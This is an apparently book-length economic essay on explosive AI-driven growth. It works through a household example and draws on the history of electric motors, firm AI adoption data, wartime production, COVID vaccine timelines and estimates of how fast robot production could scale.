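Suppose output per person grows by 25 percent a year for ten years, to 9.3 times its starting level. At 2 percent a year, this would take 113 years. A couple with a six-year-old child earn $90,000 a year and have $10,000 in savings. There is no inflation, and for now we assume their income grows as fast as output. The figures that follow are calculated from these assumptions, but anything about how people would react is conjecture.

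If the stock of buildings and equipment grows as fast as output and nobody scraps anything, 89 percent of it will be less than ten years old at the end of the decade, and about half will be less than three years old. At 3 percent growth, only 26 percent would be less than ten years old. But much of the new capital might be data centers and factories that the couple never see, so their own street could look much as it did before.

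So much building would take up most of a country's output. Jones and Tonetti's model starts with capital worth about two and a half years of output, of which 5 percent wears out each year. To make that stock grow by 25 percent a year, a country would have to invest 75 percent of its output, compared with 20 percent in their model. People would have far less left to consume at first, and their consumption would take more than five years to recover. After ten years they would consume 2.9 times as much as before the boom, although output would have risen 9.3-fold. Much cheaper or more productive machines would reduce the investment needed, and without them growth of 25 percent would be very hard to sustain.

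Interest rates would rise as well. *GATE* can't be used to calculate them, but the theory of saving behind it, named after the economist Frank Ramsey, gives a simple rule:

1 + r = (1 + δ)(1 + g)^η

In this rule, r is the interest rate after inflation, g is the growth of consumption per person, and δ is how strongly people prefer consuming now to consuming later. η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Someone who expects to be far richer in five years has little reason to save and good reason to borrow, so people will lend only at high interest rates. With δ at 1 percent and η at 1, the interest rate is 3 percent when consumption grows by 2 percent, and 26 percent when it grows by 25 percent. With η at 2, the rates are 5 and 58 percent.

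The couple want to borrow $300,000 for a house and repay it in equal yearly payments over 30 years. At 3 percent interest they would pay about $15,300 a year. At 26 percent they would pay about $78,000, or 87 percent of their income at the start. After five years of growth the same payment would take 28 percent of their income, and after ten years 9 percent. Banks would probably offer loans with payments that start low and rise with income. A neighbor who had borrowed at a fixed 3 percent before the boom would soon hardly notice the payments, but the lender would have made a terrible investment.

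| | Calculation | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | At 26% interest, $10,000 becomes about $101,000 in ten years. Kept as cash, it falls from 11% of the couple's yearly income to about 1%. | People who are slow to move their savings fall far behind. |
| Rent | If tenants keep spending the same share of income on a fixed number of homes, rents rise 9.3-fold. | Robots build many new homes, but those in the best places remain scarce. |
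| Schooling | Output grows 2.4-fold during a four-year degree and almost 15-fold during 12 years of school. | Training for a specific job is often out of date by graduation. Parents still want schools for care and company. |
| Local planning | If electricity use grows with output, a substation with 50% spare capacity is full in 22 months. At 3% growth it lasts almost 14 years. | Councils approve much larger projects in advance or shorten their hearings. |

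If a council took four years to approve a substation, the town's output would grow 2.4-fold in the meantime. At 3 percent growth, output would rise by only 13 percent, and the original plan would still be roughly right. High interest rates would also make waiting more expensive. A fixed payment due in four years is worth 89 percent of its face value today at 3 percent interest, but only 40 percent at 26 percent. Developers would therefore push much harder for quick decisions, though residents might still resist.

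The couple's income is the least certain part of the example. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) summarizes a model by the economists Korinek and Suh in which AI automates all work within 20 years. In the model, growth rises to 18 percent a year, while wages fall by about 85 percent because machines can do anything a worker can. A wage cut that large would leave the couple earning about $13,500 a year. They would still face high interest rates, and rents that depended on what richer people could pay. Explosive growth would make them poor unless they owned shares or received some of the gains through the government.

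### Output and daily life

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces for final use in a year. It includes machines that will only make more machines, and it counts a dollar of profit the same as a dollar of wages. GDP would therefore grow quickly through both the building boom and the fall in wages, even while many families saw little benefit.

Even if a family's income really did rise ninefold, its life might change less than one would expect. People who already earn nine times as much as that family have larger houses and more help, but they live under the same laws, send their children to school for the same number of years and bury their parents in much the same way. Erdil and Besiroglu cite today's rich to show that average consumption could rise enormously without new inventions, but the comparison also suggests that family customs could survive very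 fast growth. It is less useful for thinking about politics, because today's rich didn't all become rich in the same decade.

GDP can also understate change. Statisticians are often slow to include new products, and free services such as Wikipedia hardly count. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that including free content would have raised American growth by only about 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014, so past errors of this kind seem small. A larger problem is that people may keep paying other people for things AI does better. Chess programs beat every human player, but spectators still want to watch humans. If most spending went to such services, GDP might grow slowly while AI transformed warfare or energy production.

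Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but bring some dangers forward. Growth requires nearly every link in the chain to improve, whereas an attacker needs to break only one. An AI-assisted attack could lock a family out of its bank account years before AI noticeably raises the family's income.

Among large countries, China is the usual example of very fast peacetime growth. Erdil and Besiroglu note that it sustained about 10 percent a year and reached about 15 percent in its best year. Ten years at 10 percent multiplies output by 2.6, compared with 9.3 in the couple's decade. China could also copy existing technology from richer countries, while a world growing by 25 percent would have to invent most of its own. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that 30 percent is only double China's best year, and that AI would help with the building.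 But one exceptional year is a poor guide to what a country can sustain, and 30 percent is three times China's sustained rate.

Small countries that discover oil have grown faster still. Guyana began producing oil in late 2019, and its GDP grew by about 20 percent or more every year from 2020 to 2024. Much of that output came from offshore platforms and belonged to foreign companies, so the incomes of ordinary Guyanese rose by much less than GDP.

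## Electric motors then, AI in firms now

Models of explosive growth mostly leave out the years that firms need to reorganize their work around a new machine. Economists often estimate that delay from the history of the electric motor. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) tried to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity. He pointed out that in 1900, about twenty years after Edison's first power stations opened, only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machines. The microprocessor was about twenty years old in 1990.

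The table gives electric motors' share of factory power. The 1889 figure is derived from horsepower totals in *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), and the last two come from *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999).

| Year | Share of factory power from electric motors |
|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% |
| 1899 | Just under 5% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% |

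In the 1890s, electric motors' share of factory power doubled about every two years. A forecaster who extended that growth from 1899 would have expected motors to drive every factory by about 1909, which was at least twenty years too early. A straight-line forecast would have given 14 percent for 1919, less than a third of the actual share.

### From shafts to separate motors

A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned metal shafts that ran the length of every ceiling. Leather belts carried power from the shafts down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of where the work had to go next.

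The first owners to buy large motors kept all of this and replaced only the engine. Devine reports that in 1895 one basement motor, belted to the old shafts, drove 1,200 looms at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut. Owners who made this swap were often disappointed with the savings, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*

Engineers then tried "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for a few machines, and finally "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor. With unit drive, managers could arrange machines in the order that materials passed through them. Buildings no longer had to support heavy shafts, so they could be lighter and have a single story. Repairs in one department also no longer stopped the others.

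Owners could get most of these benefits only by building a new factory, and it didn't pay to scrap an old one that still worked. In David's account, fast-growing industries such as tobacco and transport equipment led the way because they needed new plants anyway. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) quotes David as saying that architects and electrical engineers had to work out the details in many kinds of factory before there were enough people who knew how to build one. Managers had to change their habits too. A stoppage in a fast, continuous process was expensive, so they began to look for steadier workers and tried harder to keep them.

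The gains were large when they came. For about three decades, output per unit of labor and capital in American manufacturing had grown by less than 1 percent a year. From 1919 to 1929, according to David and Wright, it grew by more than 5 percent a year, and productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. Devine's tables show that output per unit of capital alone fell by half between 1879 and 1919, then rose by 52 percent in the next ten years.

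### How much of the delay was human

David could statistically link only about half of the acceleration to the growth of motors that drove machines on the factory floor. David and Wright later attributed much of the acceleration to a change in the labor market. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe. After 1920, industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, so employers had a strong reason to use labor more efficiently. High investment in the 1920s also meant more new factories.

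Electricity itself had been expensive. Wengenroth (1993) notes in *How They Won the Market* that motors could hardly compete on energy costs where steam was already established. The real price of power from utilities fell substantially only after 1914 to 1917, partly because state regulation replaced control by individual towns and let companies build regional networks. An owner who waited until then may have understood motors well and calculated that they were not yet worth the cost. Expensive power, durable buildings and slow learning therefore all contributed to the forty years between the first power stations and the productivity surge, and only the learning is strictly human-paced. Historians have not worked out how many years of the delay each factor caused.

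Britain's experience suggests that some of the learning only has to happen once. Parliament created the Central Electricity Board in 1926, Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories were about as electrified as American ones. David and Wright explain that a follower can copy a finished technology without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. Japan moved through its steam age quickly for similar reasons.

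But the productivity gains didn't spread as widely as the motors did. British manufacturing productivity grew by 1.9 percent a year from 1924 to 1937, well below the American rate of the 1920s. David and Wright suspect that schools were part of the reason. American high schools were producing workers whom employers could easily train for new routines, while Britain's apprenticeships were declining without an adequate replacement. Ristuccia and Solomou, in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, compared the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and found no general productivity boost from electrification, so the American surge that usually serves as the model for AI may have been an exception.

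David's comparison with computers looked prescient once American productivity growth picked up in the 1990s. That was about 25 years after the microprocessor, compared with 40 for electricity, but two cases are too few to show that the delay is shrinking. The technologies also differ. In *General Purpose Technologies*, Jovanovic and Rousseau judge that Americans adopted electricity more broadly, but that information technology was more "revolutionary". In 1999, David and Wright themselves warned against using the electric motor to predict the computer's future, which depended on business and policy decisions that nobody had made yet.

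### "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a "normal" technology can have enormous effects. They expect such effects from AI to take decades, because AI has to pass through several stages, each with its own speed limit. The examples in the table come from Narayanan's slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*.

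| Stage | What happens | Example | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods and models | Large language models | Experiments, computing power |
| Application | Companies turn models into products | An AI code editor | Making products reliable; learning from real use |
| Adoption | People and firms start using the products | Individuals creating simple apps | Learning, trust, safety rules |
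| Adaptation | Firms, professions and governments reorganize | Extreme personalization | Changes to jobs, procedures and laws |

Much of their evidence concerns the difference between a good test result and a useful product. Epic, an American hospital software company, sold a tool to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting the doctor's diagnosis. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people are right to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Slow adoption delays better products, because developers learn about rare failures mainly from real use, which is why makers of self-driving cars have needed years on the road.

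Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust headline figures on AI use. A survey in August 2024 found that about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. If all those adults had used it at work, they would have averaged between half an hour and three and a half hours of use in a 40-hour week. The same survey found that generative AI had spread faster than personal computers, which only 20 percent of people had adopted after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive, while anyone could try a chatbot for free.

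Narayanan and Kapoor identify the slow steps and explain why they are slow, but they don't estimate how long each stage lasts, so the figure of "decades" relies heavily on the history of earlier technologies. Some effects also need no reorganization. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, acknowledges that AI companions surprised most observers. Millions of people can start confiding in a chatbot before any school, clinic or legislature changes its procedures.

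### Can AI install itself?

Unlike an electric motor, which could not plan the factory that would suit it, an AI system can write software to connect itself to a firm's records, convert old files and answer employees' questions about a new procedure. A shortage of experienced architects and engineers held back unit drive, and training more took years. But if an AI learned to reorganize an accounts department well, its developer could run thousands of copies the next day. Britain's rapid electrification supports this reply because it shows how much time a country saves when someone else has already worked out what to do.

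AI also reaches users over existing networks. Edison's customers needed a power station and cables, while the first users of ChatGPT already had a computer or phone and an internet connection. Upgrades are easier too. A factory with group drive had to remove its shafts to switch to unit drive, but a firm that has connected its systems to an AI service can often move to a better model by changing a setting.

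Existing networks mainly shorten the time to access and first use. AI that installs itself could also shorten adaptation, which makes it the more serious challenge to Narayanan and Kapoor. But much of what employees know about a firm is not in any document an AI could read. And a manager still has to decide whose jobs will change and persuade those employees to cooperate. An AI could help persuade them, but they might reasonably distrust it.

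David noticed a difference that might make firms slower to adapt to information technology than to electric motors. A factory building eventually wears out, which gives its owner a natural occasion to redesign it, but reporting lines and approval procedures don't, so an established company could keep them indefinitely. The pressure to change would have to come from competitors, especially new firms that organize their work around AI from the start. How quickly AI changes an industry would depend on how fast those firms took customers from older ones, which could be very fast in software and much slower in hospitals or electricity supply.

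*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, rightly objects that a gradual start tells us little about what comes later. But it grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" on whether the labor market will be unrecognizable by 2035. The two sides disagree more about how much AI will eventually change human life than about the next ten years of office work.

### What firms reported in 2026

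A firm has access to AI once it can buy a subscription, and uses it regularly when employees rely on it in their ordinary work. It reorganizes when it changes jobs and procedures to suit AI. Its measured productivity rises only if it then produces more with the same resources, or the same amount with fewer. Factories adopting electric motors reached the equivalent stages decades apart, so a figure for one stage of AI adoption is weak evidence about the others.

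The share of US firms telling the Census Bureau that they use AI rose from about 18 percent in November 2025 to 22 percent in July 2026 (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*). If the share keeps rising in a straight line, by half a point a month, it will reach 50 percent in early 2031. If it grows by the same percentage each month, it will get there in spring 2029, and an S-curve with a ceiling of 100 percent gives late 2029. Because the starting figures are rounded, the real increase could have been anywhere from three to five points, which moves the straight-line date by more than two years.

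Measured on the S-curve, AI is spreading about two and a half times as fast as electric motors did between 1899 and 1919. But the motor figures measure motors' share of all factory power, while the AI figure counts firms that may use AI only very lightly. A fairer comparison would need the share of work that AI does. The Census figure could also understate AI's reach, because it gives a two-person shop the same weight as a large employer. Nearly every American firm could buy AI today, so lack of access does not explain why only 22 percent use it.

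McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* comes closer to measuring reorganization. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40 percent were expanding their use of AI agents, systems that carry out multistep tasks on their own, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37 percent. That would fit David's account if firms were adding agents to old procedures, as mill owners added motors to old shafts.

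A flat share could also hide a large increase, because a firm whose gain from AI grew from 1 to 10 percent of earnings would count once in both years. Competition can also pass the benefits to customers. If every law firm drafts contracts in half the time and cuts its fees accordingly, clients are better off but the firms' profits don't change. Earnings are therefore a poor measure of output, and managers' estimates of how much AI added to earnings are themselves unreliable.

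### More code, few more releases

Software is the best place to look for an early effect because programmers adopted AI quickly and their work leaves detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no corresponding increase in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

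Amdahl's law can reproduce the gap. Suppose coding took 36 percent of the time needed for a release, AI made coding 2.8 times as fast, and everything else took as long as before. A release would then take 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or 77 percent, of the old time, so programmers could release 30 percent more. Even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only 56 percent. The remaining work includes deciding what to build, testing it and, in many firms, human review of AI-written code.

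The match doesn't prove that a bottleneck caused the gap. The 180 percent figure is the top of a range, and coding activity may have become a less meaningful measure of effort. If programmers use AI to write longer code for the same feature, or to attempt projects they later abandon, activity rises even when no slow step is holding back a finished product. Programmers might also put more into each release, and then 30 percent would understate the gain.

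Downloads suggest a different limit, on the users' side. People have only so much time to try new programs, and a firm that already has a good payroll system has little reason to download another. A team that removed every delay in its own work would still face this limit. In weak-link growth models, users' time and demand would be one more input that AI hasn't made abundant. However, AI also lets people write small programs for themselves, which may be very useful to them and never appear in download counts.

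David and Wright argue that personal computers raised office productivity less than they could have because makers and buyers favored general-purpose machines and software over systems designed for a particular group's task. An employee could produce a much better-looking report without changing how the office made decisions. A chatbot that helps each employee separately may have the same weakness, whereas agents that take over a whole process would be closer to unit drive.

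### ChatGPT and the money spent on AI

Individuals have taken up AI much faster than firms. By July 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release, about 700 million people were using it every week, roughly a tenth of the world's adults (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, *How People Use ChatGPT*, 2025). American factories, by comparison, took more than a decade after their first electric motor to get even 5 percent of their power from electricity. But more than 70 percent of ChatGPT messages were unrelated to work, up from 53 percent a year earlier. ChatGPT's growth is good evidence that a technology can spread quickly through existing networks, but much weaker evidence that workplaces are changing as fast.

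Revenue is harder to dismiss, because customers are paying. OpenAI's annualized revenue (a recent month's revenue scaled up to a year) passed $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). By August 2026 it had passed $40 billion, according to The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*. That same month, Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* put Anthropic's figure above $65 billion, based on one unnamed source.

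OpenAI's revenue can double while the share of American firms using AI rises by only a fifth, because existing customers can spend far more. A company that moves from a few chatbot subscriptions to agents that run all day still counts as one firm in the Census survey. Consumers and customers abroad also contribute revenue, but the survey doesn't cover them. Adoption shares miss much of the growth in how intensively people use AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor rightly want to measure.

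The two companies' combined revenue is about $105 billion a year, roughly a tenth of 1 percent of world output. If it doubled every year, it would exceed a tenth of today's world output after seven years, though people who extrapolate linearly will find the current figure reassuringly small. Customers would keep increasing their spending for that long only if AI earned them more than it cost, and most firms would probably have to reorganize before it did. Until then, spending can grow much faster than results. American manufacturers, for example, kept buying electric motors from 1899 to 1919 while their output per unit of capital fell by almost a third.

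## Emergency programmes: American war production and COVID-19 vaccines

American factory owners took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, partly because they could wait. The United States government decided it couldn't wait after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and again when COVID-19 arrived in 2020. Officials removed many of the usual delays within weeks or months, so the delays that remained are good candidates for real bottlenecks.

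### Output and aircraft, 1940 to 1944

In May 1940, President Roosevelt called for the capacity to build 50,000 planes a year. American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft that year. The table gives rounded official figures.

| Year | Growth of real output | Military aircraft built | Multiple of previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 9% | 6,000 | – |
| 1941 | 18% | 19,000 | 3.2 |
| 1942 | 19% | 48,000 | 2.5 |
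| 1943 | 17% | 86,000 | 1.8 |
| 1944 | 8% | 96,000 | 1.1 |

Total output grew by about 77 percent in the four years after 1940, or 15 percent a year, which is half the threshold for explosive growth. Nearly all of the increase went to the war, as military spending rose from about 2 percent of output in 1940 to roughly 40 percent at its peak. If total output in 1940 was 100, the military part grew from 2 to about 70, and everything else from 98 to about 106. These figures are rough because they apply shares at current prices to growth at constant prices, but the rest of the economy clearly grew much more slowly than the military part.

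Aircraft production followed something like an S-curve. The largest yearly increase came in 1943, and output was levelling off by 1944. Extrapolating from the 1940 and 1941 figures alone gives a 1943 forecast of 45,000 aircraft with a straight line and about 190,000 with an exponential. Actual output was about twice the linear forecast and about half the exponential one.

The official growth rates are less certain than they look because government economists at the time lacked data and assumed that munitions prices were flat. Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, illustrates the problem with two heavy bombers. The B-29 cost about three times as much as the older B-24, but it flew further, carried more bombs and had a pressurized cabin. If a B-29 was worth three B-24s, bomber prices had not risen. If it was worth only two, prices had risen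 by half, and anyone who assumed stable prices would overstate B-29 production by half. Nobody bought bombers in an ordinary market, so there is no good way to determine how many B-24s a B-29 was worth.

### Why American industry could move quickly

The United States had much idle capacity. About one in seven workers was unemployed in 1940, counting people on work relief as unemployed, compared with about one in eighty in 1944. If the newly employed were as productive as everyone else, hiring them would have raised output by about 16 percent. That was a one-time gain, and an economy that starts with full employment could not repeat it.

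Some of the work had also begun before Pearl Harbor. Britain and France had ordered American aircraft and paid for new factories, and in March 1941 Congress passed Lend-Lease, which let the government supply countries fighting Germany. But Field rejects the common belief that the economy was almost fully mobilized by the time of the attack. Factories had completed only 1 in 12 of the more than 300,000 aircraft they would build between 1940 and the end of the war, and barely 5 percent of real defense spending had occurred. Economic mobilization peaked in November 1943, less than two years after the attack. The early orders mattered mainly because they let builders start on the factories sooner.

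The government promised to buy what companies made, so they didn't need to find customers. It also paid for much of the equipment. According to Field's figures, government-owned plant added about 8 percent to the private stock of manufacturing capital in 1941 and 50 percent in 1944.

Finally, officials could decide who got scarce materials and what factories were allowed to make. The United States had built more than three million cars in 1941, but the government stopped civilian car production in February 1942. Car companies converted their plants to make tanks, trucks, engines and aircraft parts, and they also needed new buildings. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in spring 1941 and did not reach its peak rate of about one B-24 an hour until 1944. Conversion is still slow. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that completely refitting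 a car plant in the United States takes 6 to 10 months, and that building a factory from scratch takes two years or more in most Western countries.

This speed disrupted production. In 1942, shortages replaced surpluses, producers hoarded materials, and production lines stopped and started. Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, calculates that output per unit of labor and capital in manufacturing fell by 3.7 percent a year from 1941 to 1944. On this account, Americans made more because they used far more people and machines, though less efficiently. Workers got better at making each weapon, but much of what they learned became useless when the factory switched models or the war ended.

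The economist Hugh Rockoff, in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, calls the fall in productivity surprising for people brought up on stories of a production miracle. Another economist, Robert Gordon, remains skeptical. The wartime figures have the same problem with prices as the bomber figures, so Field relies more on the change from 1941 to 1948, because industry mostly served civilians in both of those years. Productivity still fell by 1.4 percent a year over that period.

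### Liberty ships

The Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel, is the most famous example of fast wartime production. American yards built 2,580 of the basic type in four years. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997) gives these figures for the four largest yards.

| Yard | Days for first ship | Days for last ship | Record | Labor hours, first ship | Labor hours, last ship |
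|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calship, Los Angeles | 273 | 48 | 31 | 1,735,000 | 475,000 |
| Richmond No. 2, California | 159 | 27 | 7 | 1,164,000 | 352,000 |
| Bethlehem-Fairfield, Baltimore | 244 | 40 | 28 | 1,199,000 | 465,000 |
| Oregon, Portland | 253 | 25 | 20 | 1,058,000 | 530,000 |

The seven-day ship was the *Robert E. Peary*. Workers at Richmond began assembling it on November 8, 1942, in front of a crowd and the press, and launched it on November 12. The historian Arthur Herman calls this a supreme feat of industrial engineering, while Thompson calls it a publicity stunt carried out under exceptional circumstances. The yard's next fastest ship took 25 days.

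Even the ordinary figures exaggerate the improvement, because they count from when workers laid the keel, and yards increasingly built large sections of a ship before that. According to Naval Gazing's *Liberty Ships Part 3*, an average ship in 1943 took 85 days, and the first 35 were spent making sections. Labor hours don't have this flaw, and at Calship they fell by 73 percent.

Economists have long cited these ships as a clear case of learning by doing, in which people become more productive simply by repeating a job. In the Calship records, Thompson found several other causes of the improvement. Workers started the first ships while the yard was still being built, and low productivity on the first dozen or so ships may explain half of the later improvement across the program. About two thirds of Calship's investment came after the government had approved the original yard, including bigger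 cranes and more welding equipment. After he accounted for these and a few smaller factors, almost no improvement was left to attribute to learning. In the published version, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001), Thompson claims more cautiously that estimates of learning are sensitive to the data on capital. If he is right, the wait for equipment held the yards back more than the time workers needed to gain experience.

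The yards also gave up some quality. Bonuses for fast work encouraged bad welding, and more than a tenth of the Liberty ships developed fractures, some of them disastrous. The more productive a yard was when it built a ship, the more likely the ship was to crack.

Government decisions took little of the time. Forty days after Pearl Harbor, Calship won a contract for 109 more ships, and officials approved money for extra welding and prefabrication equipment the same day. But the yard delivered its first ship more than 13 months after builders started work on it in January 1941. Other industries took longer. Denain and Rivière note that the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with huge government funding.

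### From genome to vaccination

The American government set up Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. Moderna, a biotechnology company, had already designed its vaccine with the National Institutes of Health. Vaccines normally pass through three phases of trials. Phase 1 is a small safety test, phase 2 tests doses and immune responses in more people, and phase 3 tests whether the vaccine prevents disease in a large group.

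| Date | Step for Moderna's vaccine | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| January 11, 2020 | Scientists in China publish the virus's genome | – |
| January 13 | Researchers settle the vaccine's design | 2 |
| March 16 | First volunteer receives a dose in phase 1 | 63 |
| July 27 | Phase 3 begins | 133 |
| November 16 | Moderna announces that the vaccine works | 112 |
| December 18 | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes it | 32 |
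| April 19, 2021 | Every American adult is eligible for a COVID-19 vaccine | 122 |
| May 25 | Half of American adults are fully vaccinated | 36 |

Designing the vaccine took 2 of the 342 days from the publication of the virus's genome to the vaccine's authorization, or 0.6 percent. By Amdahl's law, an AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have made the whole process only 0.6 percent faster. Design's share falls to 0.4 percent if the process is measured to the day when half of adults were vaccinated.

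These percentages leave out the years of research that made a two-day design possible. Scientists had already studied related coronaviruses, found a way to hold the spike protein in the right shape, and learned to deliver mRNA into cells. AI might have shortened that work a great deal, but during an outbreak of a familiar kind of virus, faster design saves hardly any time.

The program saved time mainly by running steps in parallel. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, finds that developers followed traditional practices but overlapped some trial phases with each other and with animal studies. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, companies also manufactured vaccines before they knew whether the trials would succeed. If a vaccine had failed, its doses would have been worthless. The government accepted that risk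 and spent more than $30 billion on developing, making and buying vaccines, according to Rappler.

The FDA shortened its own review even more. Moderna applied on November 30 and received emergency authorization 18 days later, whereas a standard review takes about ten months. Part of this time was saved because emergency authorization requires less evidence than full approval.

### Infections, immune responses and factories

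Phase 3 could not go much faster. Moderna gave its two doses 28 days apart and counted illnesses only from 14 days after the second, when people should have had good protection. Volunteers therefore could not contribute to the main result until 42 days after their first dose. The FDA also wanted about two months of safety data after the last dose for at least half the participants.

The researchers then had to wait for people to fall ill. Half of the 30,000 volunteers received a placebo. If 0.5 percent of that half got COVID-19 each month, there would be 75 cases a month, and the trial would reach the roughly 150 cases in Moderna's plan in two months. At 0.1 percent, it would take ten months. The autumn surge in infections therefore helped the trial finish sooner. Recruiting twice as many volunteers would have halved the wait for infections but left the 42 days unchanged. Deliberately infecting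 vaccinated volunteers would have removed most of the wait for infections, but it would have exposed people to harm, and frail people couldn't safely have taken part.

Manufacturing was the next constraint. The program had set a goal of 300 million doses, but companies had released only about 64 million by the end of January 2021. According to FDAnews, one plant waited 4 to 12 weeks for materials that, before the pandemic, suppliers had shipped within a week. By December 2020 the government had given priority to 18 supply contracts for vaccine companies. It did so under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which renewed powers from the Second World War.

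The final constraint was people's willingness to be vaccinated. More than 100 million Americans were still unvaccinated when nearly 200 million had received a vaccine. Some were too young, but many had decided against vaccination, and producing more doses could not change that.

The vaccine supports Amodei's claim that developing a drug that works very well could take about a year. But it was unusually easy to test, because COVID-19 infections were common and symptoms appeared within days. A trial of a drug to prevent dementia usually has to follow people for years, even if the drug is urgently needed.

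Urgency also doesn't guarantee a design that works. In 1984, the American health secretary hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years, but more than forty years later none has been approved. Even for COVID-19, only two of Warp Speed's six candidates had authorization by January 2021. Three others were still in phase 3, and the vaccine from Sanofi and GSK was in earlier trials. The 342-day figure is for one of the fastest candidates, and someone who had backed a single candidate in advance would probably have waited longer.

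### Emergencies as an upper limit

Both programs had advantages that few reforms have, which limits what they show about how fast institutions can move. Congress declared war on Japan the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor, with one vote against. The government could spend almost without limit, and officials could tell suppliers which orders to fill first. Giving some orders priority works only if most orders don't have it. If a government declared ten emergencies at once, the programs would compete for the same chemicals, engineers and ministers' attention.

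Officials could also measure success by counting ships or doses. People disagree much more about how to tax AI companies or support workers who lose their jobs, and more production doesn't resolve those disagreements. Emergency effort is also hard to sustain. American weapons production collapsed as soon as the war ended, and emergency measures against COVID-19 became unpopular while the disease was still spreading. 1942 and 2020 are probably far too optimistic as guides to contested reforms that take a decade.

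Estimates based on these programmes may be too pessimistic for some technical tasks. Officials improvised much of their response, and a government with a plan could start sooner. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, aims to have a vaccine ready for authorization within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Much of the early work would have to happen before the outbreak. AI could help by designing vaccines for whole families of viruses, so that researchers could test their safety before one was urgently needed.

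A more fundamental difference is that wartime production depended on human workers, and by 1944 the United States had almost no unemployed people left to hire. Human planners also had to work out where every ton of steel should go. If robots could do the physical work and AI the planning, an emergency program could manufacture its own workers.

### Robots made by people

Denain and Rivière first consider a case without that feedback, in which robots suddenly become very useful but ordinary engineers, managers and workers still run the factories. For comparison, they measured how several wars changed production. The last column of the table converts their wartime growth rates into doubling times.

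| Product | Yearly multiple before | Yearly multiple during | Doubling time during |
|---|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 months |
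| Small piloted drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months |

Denain and Rivière conclude from the cases they consider most comparable that a surge in demand raises the yearly multiple by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. The range depends on which cases are chosen, because synthetic rubber is far above it and the drones are below it.

Denain and Rivière estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They don't trust that rate, because the starting number was tiny and most buyers wanted robots for research or marketing. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current reducer production could supply about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and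 plausibly 5 to 10 million.

Ten million robots a year is small compared with the billions of people who do physical work. At that rate, factories would take a century to make a billion. If output doubled every year instead, they would make a billion in less than seven years. Most of the effect depends on whether production keeps doubling after 2030, when robots might be doing much of the building themselves.

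### Robots made by robots

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate that later pace in *The Industrial Explosion*. They ask how long a dollar's worth of factories and machines takes to produce a dollar of new value. If all that value goes into more factories and machines, the stock doubles in roughly that time. They get about one year, assuming today's physical technology and abundant AI labor to manage the work. They expect the first doublings to take a few years, and note that production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has doubled about every two years.

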